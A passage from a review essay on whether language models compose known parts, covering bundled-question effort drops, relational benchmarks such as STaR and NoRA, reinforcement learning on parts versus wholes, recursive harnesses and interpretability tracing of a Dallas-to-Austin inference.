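A model can also fail a combined prompt when it knows every part and doesn't need to combine them. When Li and colleagues put ten separately solved GPQA-Diamond questions into one prompt, Claude Opus 5's score fell by about seven points, and the models they tested wrote less reasoning for each question.

Because the questions were independent, the drop reflects a heavier load, not a failure to join dependent steps. Several other results support this reading. Accuracy did not fall on two sets of questions that need little reasoning, although a failure to handle combined prompts should have affected those too. Responses rarely came near the length limit. A given model tended to fail on the same questions however Li and colleagues grouped them (the correlation between prompts of different sizes was 0.81), while different models mostly failed on different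 questions (0.24).

Li and colleagues also avoided most of the loss by putting questions that had proved fragile into small groups and the others into large ones. Across their data sets, this cut the text the models generated by about 43% without lowering accuracy. The loss also depended on group size. With random groups of six, Claude Opus 5 scored 88.7% on GPQA-Diamond, against 89.5% when it answered the questions one at a time.

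This finding makes the compositionality gap harder to interpret, because a two-hop question is also a longer task than either of its parts. If a model spends too little effort on it, the result looks the same as a failure to combine the two facts.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, measured effort directly. They reasoned that if two questions have nothing to do with each other, a model should need about as much reasoning for the pair as for the two separately. Let C₁ and C₂ be the average number of tokens of reasoning for each question alone, and C₁₂ the number for both together. Their measure of deviation is

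mean of |C₁₂ − (C₁ + C₂)| ÷ mean of (C₁ + C₂)

A score of 0 means that a model uses as many reasoning tokens on a pair of questions as on the two questions separately. On 250 pairs of mathematics questions, 11 models scored between 0.32 and 0.53, and most pairs received fewer tokens than their two questions did separately. In an extreme case, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 2,177 tokens on a question about cookies and 3,547 on one about a polynomial, and solved both every time. When the two were combined, it used 732 tokens instead of 5,724 and was right only a quarter of the time, which gives this pair a score of 0.87.

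Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with 500 questions from CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Reasoning effort failed to add up on these questions too. For the three small models they tried, the gap between the sum and the actual effort was 0.475, 0.479 and 0.481 of the sum. Two of these models had much smaller gaps on mathematics, at 0.322 and 0.337.

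The measure counts deviations in both directions, and the length of a model's reasoning varies between attempts, so even a model whose effort was additive on average would score above 0. The measure also doesn't capture accuracy. A model that answers two easy questions with less reasoning than before may have cut only unnecessary reasoning, as Li and colleagues found for questions that need little thought.

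## Whether models can combine relations that do not form a single chain

The two-hop questions in the previous section follow a chain, for example from Hamlet to Denmark to Copenhagen. Many everyday inferences combine relations that do not form a single chain. Whether a boy lives with his mother may depend on his age, and the only clue to his age may be a link to a schoolmate who has no connection with the mother. Several benchmarks test such inferences by asking the model to work out a relation missing from a graph whose relations obey strict rules. Having one correct answer per question avoids a weakness of CGGC, where many sentences are acceptable and most of the scores depend on the wording of a reference.

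### Relations along one path

CLUTRR, a benchmark from 2019, contains stories about invented families and asks how two of the people are related. Suppose that Tom is Ana's brother, Ana is Karl's daughter and Karl is Piet's brother. To find out how Tom is related to Piet, a solver shortens the chain one link at a time:

1. Tom is the brother of Karl's daughter, so he is Karl's son.
2. Tom is the son of Piet's brother, so he is Piet's nephew.

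Each step replaces two neighbouring links with one, so a path of any length shrinks to a single link. Das, Peñaloza and colleagues (2025) call this path-based reasoning in *When No Paths Lead to Rome*. The CLUTRR training problems need at most four steps and the test problems up to ten, so the benchmark mainly tests productivity.

Standard graph neural networks, which pass information along the links of a graph, do poorly on the longer chains. More specialised methods score almost perfectly, but Das and colleagues point out that the most successful ones exploit the fact that a single path always contains the answer, and some can use only a single path. Their high scores therefore show that the rules can be learned, but not that a network would discover by itself which links matter. Khalid and colleagues mention a 2024 evaluation in which the language models of that time struggled with CLUTRR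 even when they wrote out their reasoning.

A more recent study suggests that language models now have little trouble with short chains. In *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength*, Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno (2026) gave people and language models the same questions. Each prompt listed the friend, enemy, parent and child links among six people (such as "the enemy of Amber = Dana"), worked through one example, and then asked a question such as "Who is Amber's parent's friend?"

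Half of the questions asked which person the phrase referred to, and the other half asked for a formula showing how the phrase is built, such as friend(parent(amber)). In half of each kind, arbitrary letters replaced the names and relations, giving formulas such as x(k(h)). The five models were GPT-4.1, o3-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5-32B and a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained to reason on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. Human participants answered only questions with two links.

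| Answer | Notation | People, two links | Models, two links | Models, five links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Names | 84.4 | 96.5 | 86.5 |
| Person | Letters | 81.3 | 84.0 | 55.8 |
| Formula | Names | 89.1 | 97.8 | 95.8 |
| Formula | Letters | 53.1 | 93.8 | 91.5 |

Evelo and colleagues conclude that people are better at finding the person and models are better at writing the formula. They suggest that models lack the grounding people get from dealing with real people and things. The human scores only partly support the conclusion. With ordinary names, people did slightly better on the formula than on the person, and they did worse on formulas overall only because of the formulas made of arbitrary letters.

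The models' pattern also has a simpler explanation. A model can write friend(parent(amber)) just by rearranging the words of the question, but to find the person it has to look up every link, and each look-up is another chance to make a mistake. As the number of links grew, the models' accuracy fell much more in finding the person than in writing formulas.

Training in step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy at finding the right person from 25% to 77.5% on the hardest items, which had five links and arbitrary letters. Each figure is based on 80 questions, so the difference is far too large to be due to chance. The result fits the view that models compose when they can work in steps.

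The comparison with people is less reliable. Evelo and colleagues recruited 40 participants online and dropped the eight who got any of four single-link control questions wrong. The other 32 worked from written instructions under time pressure. People might do better in a more natural setting, so it is safer to conclude that the models matched these participants on two-link chains than that models surpass people in general.

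### Several paths that each narrow the answer

In the family example, each pair of links gives one definite result, but a pair of spatial or temporal relations often leaves several possibilities. The benchmark *STaR* therefore requires a solver to combine partial information from several paths.

Its spatial problems use eight relations, exactly one of which holds between any two regions. The regions can be apart, touch, partly overlap or coincide, or one can lie inside the other. There are four ways to lie inside, because either region can be the inner one and it may or may not touch the outer one's edge.

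Suppose that region a touches region b, and b partly overlaps region c. Then c cannot lie inside a or coincide with it, because the part of b that overlaps c would also overlap a, and a and b only touch. That leaves five of the eight possible relations between a and c, so this path alone does not settle how they are related.

Suppose there is also a region d, which lies inside a without touching its edge and partly overlaps c. Then a and c must share some area, so they are neither apart nor merely touching. Region a cannot lie inside c or coincide with it, because d would then lie inside c too. This path therefore leaves three possible relations between a and c.

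| Path from a to c | Relations still possible |
|---|---|
| a touches b, b partly overlaps c | apart; touching; partly overlapping; a inside c, at its edge; a inside c, away from its edge |
| a contains d, d partly overlaps c | partly overlapping; c inside a, at its edge; c inside a, away from its edge |
| Both paths | partly overlapping |

The answer is the only relation possible on both paths. This intersection step distinguishes the problem from a calculation with merging branches, where each branch gives a single value. Longer paths also require more work. If five relations remain possible after two links, a solver has to combine each of the five with the next link and collect all the results.

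Khalid and colleagues tested language models on these problems. Their prompt contained the full composition table, which lists the possible results for every pair of relations, so the models had to apply the rules but not learn them. The temporal problems work in the same way, with 13 relations between stretches of time, such as one ending exactly when another begins. The accompanying table shows the accuracy of o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, on paths of nine links.

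| Number of paths | Spatial problems (%) | Temporal problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 78 |
| 2 | 48 | 44 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 |
| Guessing | 12.5 | 7.7 |

Each score comes from 50 problems. The fall from one spatial path to two is far beyond chance, but the fall from two to three is less certain. More paths also mean more links and so more chances for ordinary slips, but these alone would cause a smaller decline. If o3-mini handled every path as reliably as a single one, it would get two paths right about 81% of the time and three about 73% of the time, much more often than it actually did.

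That doesn't prove that the intersection itself is the obstacle. A single path has to determine the answer alone, but when there are several, each can leave many relations possible, so following any one of them takes more work than in a single-path problem. o3-mini may have lost track of the possibilities before it had anything to intersect. Khalid and colleagues found that its accuracy fell roughly linearly as the number of required intersections rose, but problems with more intersections are also larger.

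Two smaller reasoning models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, have public written reasoning that shows how they approached the problems. They tried to list every path between the two regions or time intervals, but the share they found fell exponentially as the number of paths increased. The 7-billion-parameter model also wrote less when there were more paths, even though those problems were harder. Li and colleagues saw a similar drop in effort when they put several questions into one prompt, so reduced effort may explain some of the failures here too.

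Some models also used shortcuts instead of the intended reasoning. If every link on a path except one means "coincides with", the remaining link gives the answer, whatever the other paths contain. Khalid and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on 57,600 spatial examples and tested it on problems with two paths of nine links. It solved all ten problems where the answer was that the regions coincide, which is only possible when such a path exists. It solved none of the 17 where the source region lay inside the target, away from its edge. This looks very much like the matching of familiar patterns that sceptics describe. In contrast, o3-mini solved some problems for nearly every spatial relation but did not solve all the problems for any of them, which suggests that it applied the table systematically but made many mistakes.

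Some neural networks can solve these problems. *Systematic Relational Reasoning With Epistemic Graph Neural Networks* (2024) introduced a specialised graph network that learned to combine several paths accurately. According to Khalid and colleagues, such methods achieve near-perfect scores even though they have to learn the composition table from examples. However, the network has an advantage because its designers built it to combine the results of different paths.

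### Facts that lie on no path

In STaR, every useful fact still lies on some path between the two regions. Das and colleagues built NoRA to remove this restriction, using everyday rules about kinship, school, work and home. In their opening example, Ann is Todd's maternal aunt, but inferring this requires considering Wes, who is not on any path between Ann and Todd.

Another of their examples shows the steps in full. The story contains these facts:

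- John is Mary's child.
- John lives in Rome.
- John and Eve are schoolmates.
- Mary and Bob are colleagues.
- Bob lives in either Paris or Rome.

The question is how Mary is connected with Rome. The path from Mary to John to Rome is not enough to show that she lives there, because adult children often live elsewhere. But John and Eve are schoolmates, and under NoRA's rules schoolmates are underage, so John is a minor. Underage children live with their parents, so Mary lives in Rome. Colleagues also live in the same place, so Bob lives in Rome too, which rules out Paris. The answer depends on the link between John and Eve, even though that link is not on the path from Mary to Rome.

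Das and colleagues measure this with the off-path edge count, the number of links in the derivation that are not on any direct path between the two things in the question. The count is 1 for Mary and Rome. A method that looks only along paths would discard the link to Eve as irrelevant.

They first trained several kinds of network on stories with a count of at most 2 and tested them on stories with a count of at least 3. The best was the Edge Transformer, a variant of the transformer designed for reasoning about relations. Its two versions got 89% and 90% of new problems right when the problems resembled the training data, but only 6% and 4% of those with more off-path links. More than one relation can hold between two people, and a network had to name all of them to get credit, so answering "aunt" but missing "maternal aunt" counted as wrong. On a measure that gives credit for partly correct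 answers, the same two versions scored 0.41 and 0.50 out of 1.

These networks had to learn the rules from examples. Language models got an easier version of the test, with all the rules in the prompt, two worked examples and no ambiguous facts. o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, was almost perfect when the off-path edge count was 0. When the count was 3, it solved none of the problems that needed seven steps. o4-mini did slightly worse than o3 overall.

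The models' difficulty is unlikely to come from unfamiliar rules. When Das and colleagues showed o4-mini the conditions of each rule and asked for the conclusion, it completed 96.1% of the 284 rules correctly. The difficulty more likely lies in finding the relevant facts. NoRA stories have 20 to 50 people and places and 30 to 75 facts. If the answer lies along a path, a model can start at one end and follow the links, but an off-path fact could be anywhere in the story. When asked to list the rules it had used, o3 named mostly correct ones but left out many that the problem required, especially when there were off-path links.

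### Shortcuts and a fairer version

The number of steps in a derivation can be a misleading measure of difficulty. If Tim is Lisa's father and Mona is Lisa's sister, most people see in one step that Mona is Tim's daughter. With NoRA's deliberately minimal rules, the derivation takes six steps because it has to establish separately that Lisa is Tim's child, that Mona is also his child, and that Mona is female.

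This affected o3's scores, which rose slightly on some of the longest problems. NoRA has no rule that a sibling's sibling is also a sibling, so deriving this through the parents takes at least four steps. o3 applied the rule directly instead. Every problem of more than nine steps that it solved contained this pattern. Das and colleagues call it a shortcut, but the inference is sound and a person would make it too, so those problems were easier than their labelled depth. The number of off-path edges doesn't depend on how the designers phrase the rules, so o3's failures on problems with three off-path edges are better evidence than any result by depth.

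A second kind of shortcut let the trained networks ignore ambiguity. In one story, Rob's colleague is either Sean or Shah. Shah is underage and cannot have colleagues, so it must be Sean. A network needs this inference to work out where Rob lives, but not to work out that Rob is Daisy's brother. Only 390 of the 6,452 test problems meant to be ambiguous required resolving the ambiguity. The Edge Transformer got 51% of those 390 right and 81% of the rest.

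NoRA v1.1 corrects some of these faults. It drops the ambiguous facts, changes a few rules to address the shortcuts o3 used, and guarantees that every test problem can be assembled from training problems. For example, suppose two training stories have two off-path links each. One states that Ty is Joe's maternal grandmother, and the other contains facts from which a solver can derive that relation. Replacing the statement with those facts, with the names matched up, produces a new problem with four off-path links. A learner that can solve both training problems and combine the solutions can solve the new one.

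One objection to some tests is that they require information the training data never supplied. The guarantee lets Das and colleagues rule out this explanation for why the networks still did badly on off-path problems in v1.1. The objection was already weaker for o3, which received every rule in the prompt.

Off-path reasoning is harder in some worlds than in others. Das and colleagues also built a world of drugs, genes and diseases, where a drug can treat a disease only if it relieves the disease and has no side effects, which are off the path from drug to disease. On problems with three off-path links, the networks they tested got between 47% and 77% right, far more than on NoRA. This world has 55 rules, compared with NoRA's 284, and fewer possible relations between any two things. Difficulty therefore seems to depend on the number of rules and relations a network has to choose between,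 as well as on the shape of the graph.

*Project Auto-World* (2026) examined what else makes these problems hard. Language models wrote programs that generated new problems, and an automated search kept the programs whose problems an Edge Transformer most often got wrong. No problem involved more than eight entities. The study then tested how well the number of steps, the off-path edge count and the ratio of steps to entities predicted the Edge Transformer's errors, using a score that is 0 if these measures fully determine the errors and 1 if they are no help. The measures predicted errors less well on problems from two of the programs, where the score was between 0.76 and 0.88, than on NoRA's own test sets, where it was between 0.44 and 0.61.

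Every network in the analysis failed on one problem with only five people, although its off-path edge count is 0. The count includes only links stated in the story, but solving this problem requires inferring an off-path fact, that one person is female. Adding inferred off-path facts to the prediction explained more of the errors. The solvers in *Project Auto-World* were small networks trained for the task, so language models might not fail on the same problems.

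The problems generated by the search were also useful for training. A network trained on problems from 13 sources, and then on further rounds of generated problems, got 86% to 87% right on problems from earlier searches, while networks trained on a single search got 50% to 68%. On the hardest set, the wider training raised the score from 3% or 4% to 57%. As with COGS, more varied training data made new combinations much easier.

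### How far the results apply to newer models

These studies tested language models from 2024 and 2025, and Khalid and colleagues warned that their conclusions could soon be out of date. The scores of o3-mini and o3 are therefore evidence about early reasoning models, not about the models of late 2026.

Models' recent success with mathematical proofs is a reason to expect better results now. A step in a proof often draws on several earlier results at once, and some of the relevant facts have no obvious connection to the statement being proved. Models that proved long-open conjectures in 2026 must combine facts in this way at least some of the time, though they may not do so reliably for an ordinary story with 50 people.

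*Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues, August 2026) builds problems from one to four standard graph tasks, such as finding a shortest path. Models still scored about 20 points lower on average when a problem combined four tasks than when it had only one. The benchmark combines whole procedures rather than relations, so these results bear only indirectly on STaR and NoRA.

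The same study suggests that classical graph tasks are close to solved when a model can write code, because mature software libraries already contain the algorithms. Writing code would probably work for STaR too, since a well-known procedure solves its problems quickly by repeatedly combining and intersecting the possible relations until nothing changes. A current coding agent could very likely write that procedure. Recognising the problem and translating it correctly would be a real achievement, but the program would do the combining. To find out whether a model can combine the paths in its own reasoning, researchers would have to test it without code.

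### Why the order of difficulty in CGGC is different

At first sight, these results match what Fu and Frank found with CGGC, since simple chains seem to be the easiest in both cases. Llama 2 had the smallest gap on transitive graphs, such as dog to tail to wag, and the largest on common-target graphs, such as oven and fridge to kitchen.

The resemblance is misleading because three concepts joined by two links always form a single path if one ignores the arrows. Oven, kitchen and fridge form a path just as dog, tail and wag do. The arrows hardly matter in a family graph, since "parent of" read backwards is "child of". So by the standards of CLUTRR, STaR and NoRA, all three of Fu and Frank's graph types are the easiest kind, a single path of two links and nothing else.

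In STaR and NoRA, a model derives a relation that the graph leaves out. In CGGC, the graph already contains the relations, and the model has to express them together in a sentence. CGGC has no question about how two end points are related, so the distinction between facts on the path and off it does not apply. When there are several paths, a good CGGC answer uses only the one that suits the scene, whereas a STaR answer has to take account of every path that narrows the result.

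Finally, CGGC ranks graph types by the gap in performance between two kinds of demonstration, whereas the other benchmarks rank problems by the share that a model gets right. A graph type could have a small gap and still be very hard if the model does badly with both kinds.

The intersection queries that Fang and colleagues built from ATOMIC are a closer everyday counterpart to STaR, because the solver must keep only the possibilities that fit both events. But everyday facts seldom obey strict rules, and crowd workers often rejected the graph's answers. NoRA has both familiar relations and a single correct answer, but it achieves this with rules that are sometimes too strict. For example, its rule that all schoolmates are underage is wrong about university students.

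## Whether training on the parts teaches the combination

If language models had a general ability to compose, a model that had learned every part of a task could do the whole task without further training. Researchers check this by training one copy of a model on the parts and another on whole tasks, then testing each copy on both the parts and whole tasks. Most recent tests use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at each problem, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely.

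### Single operations and whole sequences

He and colleagues ran this comparison on data structures, which are standard ways for programs to store information, such as arrays (ordered lists), heaps and search trees. A part is one operation on a structure. For example, inserting 4 at position 2 of the array [1, 2, 3], counting from 0, gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A whole task is a series of operations. If the model must then delete the element at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, the array becomes [2, 4, 3], then [2, 5, 4, 3]. The model has to keep track of the intermediate arrays, but only the final array counts.

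He and colleagues sort whole tasks into three levels according to which operations need the results of others.

| Level | Task in the experiment | Added difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One skill repeated in a chain | a series of insertions | staying correct over many steps |
| Several skills in a chain | insertions mixed with deletions | switching between skills |
| Branches that merge | building a segment tree | retrieving results from separate branches |

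A segment tree repeatedly splits a list of numbers in half until each piece holds one number, then works back up, storing a summary of every piece that includes the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers in it. In [2, −3, 4, 1], the best run in the left half sums to 2 and the best in the right half to 5. A run can also cross the middle, so the model must add the best run that ends at the middle (−1) to the best that starts there (5), which gives 4. The answer is 5, the largest of the three sums. When the model finishes the right half, its results for the left half are some way back in the text it has written.

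They trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, for the same number of steps, one only on single operations and the other only on whole tasks. The training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and the test problems had lengths up to 30. The reward was 1 if the final answer was right and 0 otherwise.

Training on single insertions gave only marginal gains on series of insertions, and training on single operations gave little or no gain once deletions were mixed in. The two copies differed most on segment trees. Both were nearly perfect at the separate operations, but the copy trained only on those quickly fell to almost zero on whole trees as the trees grew. The copy trained on whole tasks did substantially better at all three levels and largely kept or improved its accuracy on single operations, although it also got much worse as the trees grew. Two other open models showed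 the same asymmetry on mixed insertions and deletions.

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reports a similar experiment. A model that had learned from worked examples of three-step chains scored 4.8% on new four-step chains. Reinforcement learning on single functions raised the score to 14.8%, while the same amount on three-step chains raised it to 42.6%.

Some of the difference He and colleagues found may come from extra practice, since a whole task contains several operations and both copies of the model trained for the same number of steps. Extra practice cannot explain the result on segment trees, where neither copy had much left to learn about the separate operations.

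### Compounding errors and unfamiliar states

He and colleagues explain the asymmetry with a bound on how often a model fails at whole tasks:

probability of failure ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the model's error rate on single operations, and C measures how well the practice problems cover the situations that arise in whole tasks. C is the largest result, across all situations that can occur in a correct solution, of dividing the average number of times a situation occurs by its share of the practice problems.

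If the practice problems match the whole tasks perfectly, C equals the number of steps. With an error rate of 2% and ten steps, the model fails at most 20% of the time. But if one situation occurs in every whole task and makes up only one in 1,000 practice problems, C is at least 1,000. The bound is then at least 20, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. Mixed operations can easily cause such a mismatch. For example, a deletion in the middle of a series starts from whatever structure the earlier insertions left, and practice on single deletions may rarely include such structures.

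In a branching segment tree, the model must also often choose which of two pieces to work on next. Single-operation problems never require that choice, so even a perfect score on them doesn't show how the model will handle it.

Conversely, the first step of a whole task is a single operation. If a mistake there always spoils the final answer, a model that usually completes the task must usually get that operation right.

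Neither this bound nor Dziri and colleagues' calculation for long tasks shows that models fail to compose, because occasional errors in single operations could produce much of the same pattern. A segment tree for 30 numbers takes 147 operations, so a model that got each one right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would complete the tree correctly only 23% of the time. Because He and colleagues score only final answers, their results cannot distinguish such errors from an inability to combine the operations.

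### A failure that slips do not explain

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, come closer to isolating that inability. They invented thousands of people and trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to answer questions that take two to five steps. Some questions depend only on facts the model memorised in training, some only on facts in the prompt, and mixed questions on both. For example, to name the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's new chief editor, the model might read in the prompt who the editor is and recall the rest.

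On familiar sequences of relations, models trained only on memory questions answered 94% of new ones correctly, and models trained only on prompt questions answered 99%. If mixing the two kinds added no difficulty, a model trained on both should answer over 90% of mixed questions correctly, but it answered 35%. The mixed questions had no more steps than the others, so errors accumulating over extra steps cannot explain the gap. In 86% of the wrong answers that Cheng and colleagues analysed, the first mistake came at a step that needed a fact from the prompt, and the model often made one up instead.

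They also trained a model directly on 180,919 mixed questions with worked answers. The table shows accuracy on mixed questions, in per cent.

| Training with worked answers | Familiar sequence of relations | New sequence of familiar relations | Sequence with an unpractised relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of part | 35.2 | 28.2 | 24.1 |
| Mixed questions | 90.3 | 76.3 | 18.4 |

Cheng and colleagues stress the drop to 18.4% and conclude that training on worked answers leads to memorisation. But the middle column matters more for compositional generalisation, because its questions use known relations in a new order, while those in the last column also require a relation that the model never practised using in questions. Training on mixed questions worked fairly well in the middle column.

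The best method was to teach both parts first and then use reinforcement learning on mixed questions. With 12,800 mixed questions, about 7% of the full set, the model roughly matched one trained on all of them. When Cheng and colleagues left out either kind of part, the same reinforcement learning produced little generalisation. In this experiment, the model needed both the parts and some practice in combining them.

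### How much practice in combining is enough

Studies disagree about whether that practice has to include worked examples. Yuan, Chen and colleagues report in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that models gain new skills in reinforcement learning by composing old ones. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reports that models first learned separate functions without seeing any combination, and that reinforcement learning then helped them learn to combine the functions and apply that ability in new settings.

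*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result. Its problems are chains of small calculations, each using the previous answer. Reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts substantially improved a model that had seen worked examples with two parts. Without those examples, it brought no improvement, even though the model could do the separate calculations.

One likely reason is that a model learns from rewards only if some of its attempts succeed. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), reinforcement learning alone on chains of four text operations left accuracy below 3%. A first stage of training on combinations raised it to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then added another ten percentage points with half the total training budget. Yuan and colleagues' models may have succeeded often enough at the start to learn from rewards, though the two studies also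 differ in other ways.

A model that can combine two parts can often combine more. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. Training on these pairs raised a four-billion-parameter model's accuracy on problems with three parts from 40.3% to 69.4%. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models solved games with more numbers and arranged the calculations in ways that were new to them. They learned balanced arrangements, such as (a + b) × (c − d), before deeply nested ones, and remained unreliable when the nesting was on the right, as in a − (b × (c + d)).

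The result also depends on the type of task. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on each above 69%, but almost all the models that had mastered two skills failed on problems that needed both. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found better results in programming. A model practised writing simulations with one feature at a time, such as gravity or a moving box. It then wrote fully correct programs for 60% to 70% of the problems in some pairings of features it had not seen in training. The paper's explanation is that a model can merge two pieces of code, whereas a mathematical problem may need a new line of reasoning to connect the skills.

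The failures after training on parts are hard to reconcile with a general ability to compose, and they fit the view that models rely on familiar patterns. But the successes on longer chains and new pairings are what supporters of composition expect, since a model that had only copied the combinations in its training data would not handle them. These successes also agree with Lake and Baroni's finding that a network can learn to compose if its training rewards composing.

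### Splitting a task into familiar pieces

Developers can keep a model from ever receiving an unfamiliar combination, instead of training it to handle one. They can do this through the harness, the program that controls what text goes into each call to the model and what happens to its output. Many agent harnesses add every action and result to one growing prompt, which looks less and less like anything the model was trained on as the task gets longer.

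*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a recursive harness that stores a long text as a variable in a programming environment instead of putting it in the prompt. The main model, or root, writes code that inspects the text, cuts it up, sends pieces to fresh calls of a language model, and combines the answers. Each call then receives a short, ordinary prompt, even if the whole task is new.

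In one task from the November 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, a model must decide which of two types of question is more common in a long list. The types are not labelled, so the model has to work out from each question whether its answer is, say, a place or a person. In training, a root model received 787 questions. It split them into batches of 20, had a separate call label each batch, counted the labels in code and compared the totals, using 41 calls in all. In a test with 6,374 questions, it wrote essentially the same program and used 321 calls, so both the plan and the job given to each call were familiar from training.

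Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, by reinforcement learning on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. They did this with four set-ups:

- the model alone, with the whole text in its prompt
- Pi, a harness for coding agents, which can search files and hand work to helper copies of the model
- a code-only harness, in which the model can write programs but cannot call other copies
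- the recursive harness

The table shows scores from 0 to 1 on the long versions.

| Task | Times longer | Model alone | Pi | Code only | Recursive, before training | Recursive, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCRv2 (finding planted passages) | 64 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| GraphWalks (following links) | 2–8 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| LongBench-Pro (mixed tasks) | 8 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
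| OOLONG (labelling and counting) | 8 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| OOLONG-Pairs (listing pairs of users) | 4 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Ada-LEval (choosing the best answer) | 16 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

After training, the recursive harness scored highest on every task, but its lead varied. It scored barely higher than the model alone on LongBench-Pro, and its ten-point lead on Ada-LEval could be chance, since there were only 50 test questions. The model alone scored 0.01 on MRCRv2, mostly because those texts run to millions of tokens and it normally takes at most about 262,000.

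The other harnesses failed for different reasons. The code-only harness did well on GraphWalks, where a short program can follow the links, but scored zero on OOLONG because code cannot determine what a question is about.

Pi could call helpers, but it sometimes learned a bad plan. In one training run on OOLONG, it asked a helper to use a shell command to count the lines with each of two labels, although the labels were not in the file. The counts came back as 12 and 1, so Pi answered that the first label was more common, which happened to be right and earned full reward. On a file eight times longer, it made the same requests, got the same counts and gave the same answer, which was wrong. Rewarding only the final answer can therefore reinforce a method that does not work.

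The gains also carried over poorly to tasks that needed a different plan. On eight harder benchmarks, training on the short tasks raised the average score of a stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, only from 46.1 to 48.5. Zhang and colleagues raised it to 58.5 by having another model, Claude Opus 5.5, work out a suitable plan for each benchmark and build practice tasks around it. As in the early experiments where researchers showed GPT-3 how to split up a command, the model learned to apply a plan to new material but did not find the plan itself.

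Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the model could combine whole tasks. They took 87 tasks that the trained model solved 97.5% of the time and linked them in groups of four, with each task unlocking the next. If the tasks did not affect one another, the model should have completed about 90% of the groups. It completed 55.2%, even with two attempts at each task. Some of this shortfall probably comes from selection, because a model tends to do worse on retesting when the tasks were chosen for its high scores. But after further training to solve one task and pass the rest to a fresh copy of the harness, the model completed 77.5%, so much of the difficulty came from doing all four in one prompt. Hinting at this approach without the training lowered completion from 55.2% to 47.2%.

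### Whether the model composes or the system does

One answer is that the system as a whole composes but the neural network does not. Ordinary code splits the text, stores the intermediate results and adds them up, while the network receives only short inputs like those it has handled before. Zhang and colleagues distinguish decomposition of the text from decomposition at the neural level, and they study only the first. The same network did much worse on most of these tasks when it had to process everything in one prompt. A sceptic can therefore accept every score in the table and still hold that the network matches familiar fragments. Fodor and Pylyshyn could add that the part of the system that reliably combines things is a programming language, the kind of symbolic system they said a composing mind needs.

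The other answer credits the model, because it writes the program. Nobody else specifies that the program should label questions in batches of 20 and then count them. The programming environment can run any plan, so the model has to choose one that fits the task. Similarly, we credit a person with multiplying two long numbers on paper, even though they never hold the whole calculation in mind.

Other designs go further and leave all the splitting and joining to the network, while the surrounding software only controls what it reads at each moment. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), the model writes a special marker to open a sub-problem, and a fresh copy of the model works on it and returns an answer. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies the same arrangement, in which the working copy reads only the current sub-problem and the main text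 receives only the answer.

When predicting whether an AI product will handle a new task, the whole system matters, because a good harness can make up for a network's weakness with long inputs. When explaining what a network has learned, the harness is a confounding factor, so experiments that train a network on parts and test it on wholes are more informative. Both kinds of evidence show that models combine familiar pieces much more reliably when they already have a plan for combining them.

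A harness would probably help less with items like those in CGGC. The prompts are already short, and using code to join a sentence about cheese and pizza to one about pizza and an oven would not guarantee a plausible scene. At least one call to the model would have to process all three concepts together, so the network would still have to combine them itself.

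## Whether composition can be seen inside the model

A right answer does not show how a model reached it. A model could complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas. It could also link Dallas directly to Austin because the two names often appeared together in its training data. To tell these routes apart, researchers examine the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer, and change some of them to see how this affects the answer.

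### A traced intermediate step

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model released in October 2024 by Anthropic, the AI company where they work. Single units in a language model usually respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a replacement model that imitates the original with 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas. They then traced which features drove which others while the model completed the Dallas sentence.

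The features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and the features for "capital" activated others that push the model towards naming a capital. Together, they led the model to answer "Austin". A direct path from Dallas to Austin was also active, so the model worked out the answer through Texas and recalled it directly at the same time.

Because the trace describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave answers that were not capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with California features, found by putting Oakland in place of Dallas in the same sentence. The model answered "Sacramento", although Dallas was still in the prompt.

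A memorised link between Dallas and Austin cannot produce "Sacramento", so the second step must have used whichever state the network represented at that point, as recombining known parts requires. For some replacements that were not US states, however, the researchers had to insert the new features more strongly to change the answer, so the step did not work equally easily with every input.

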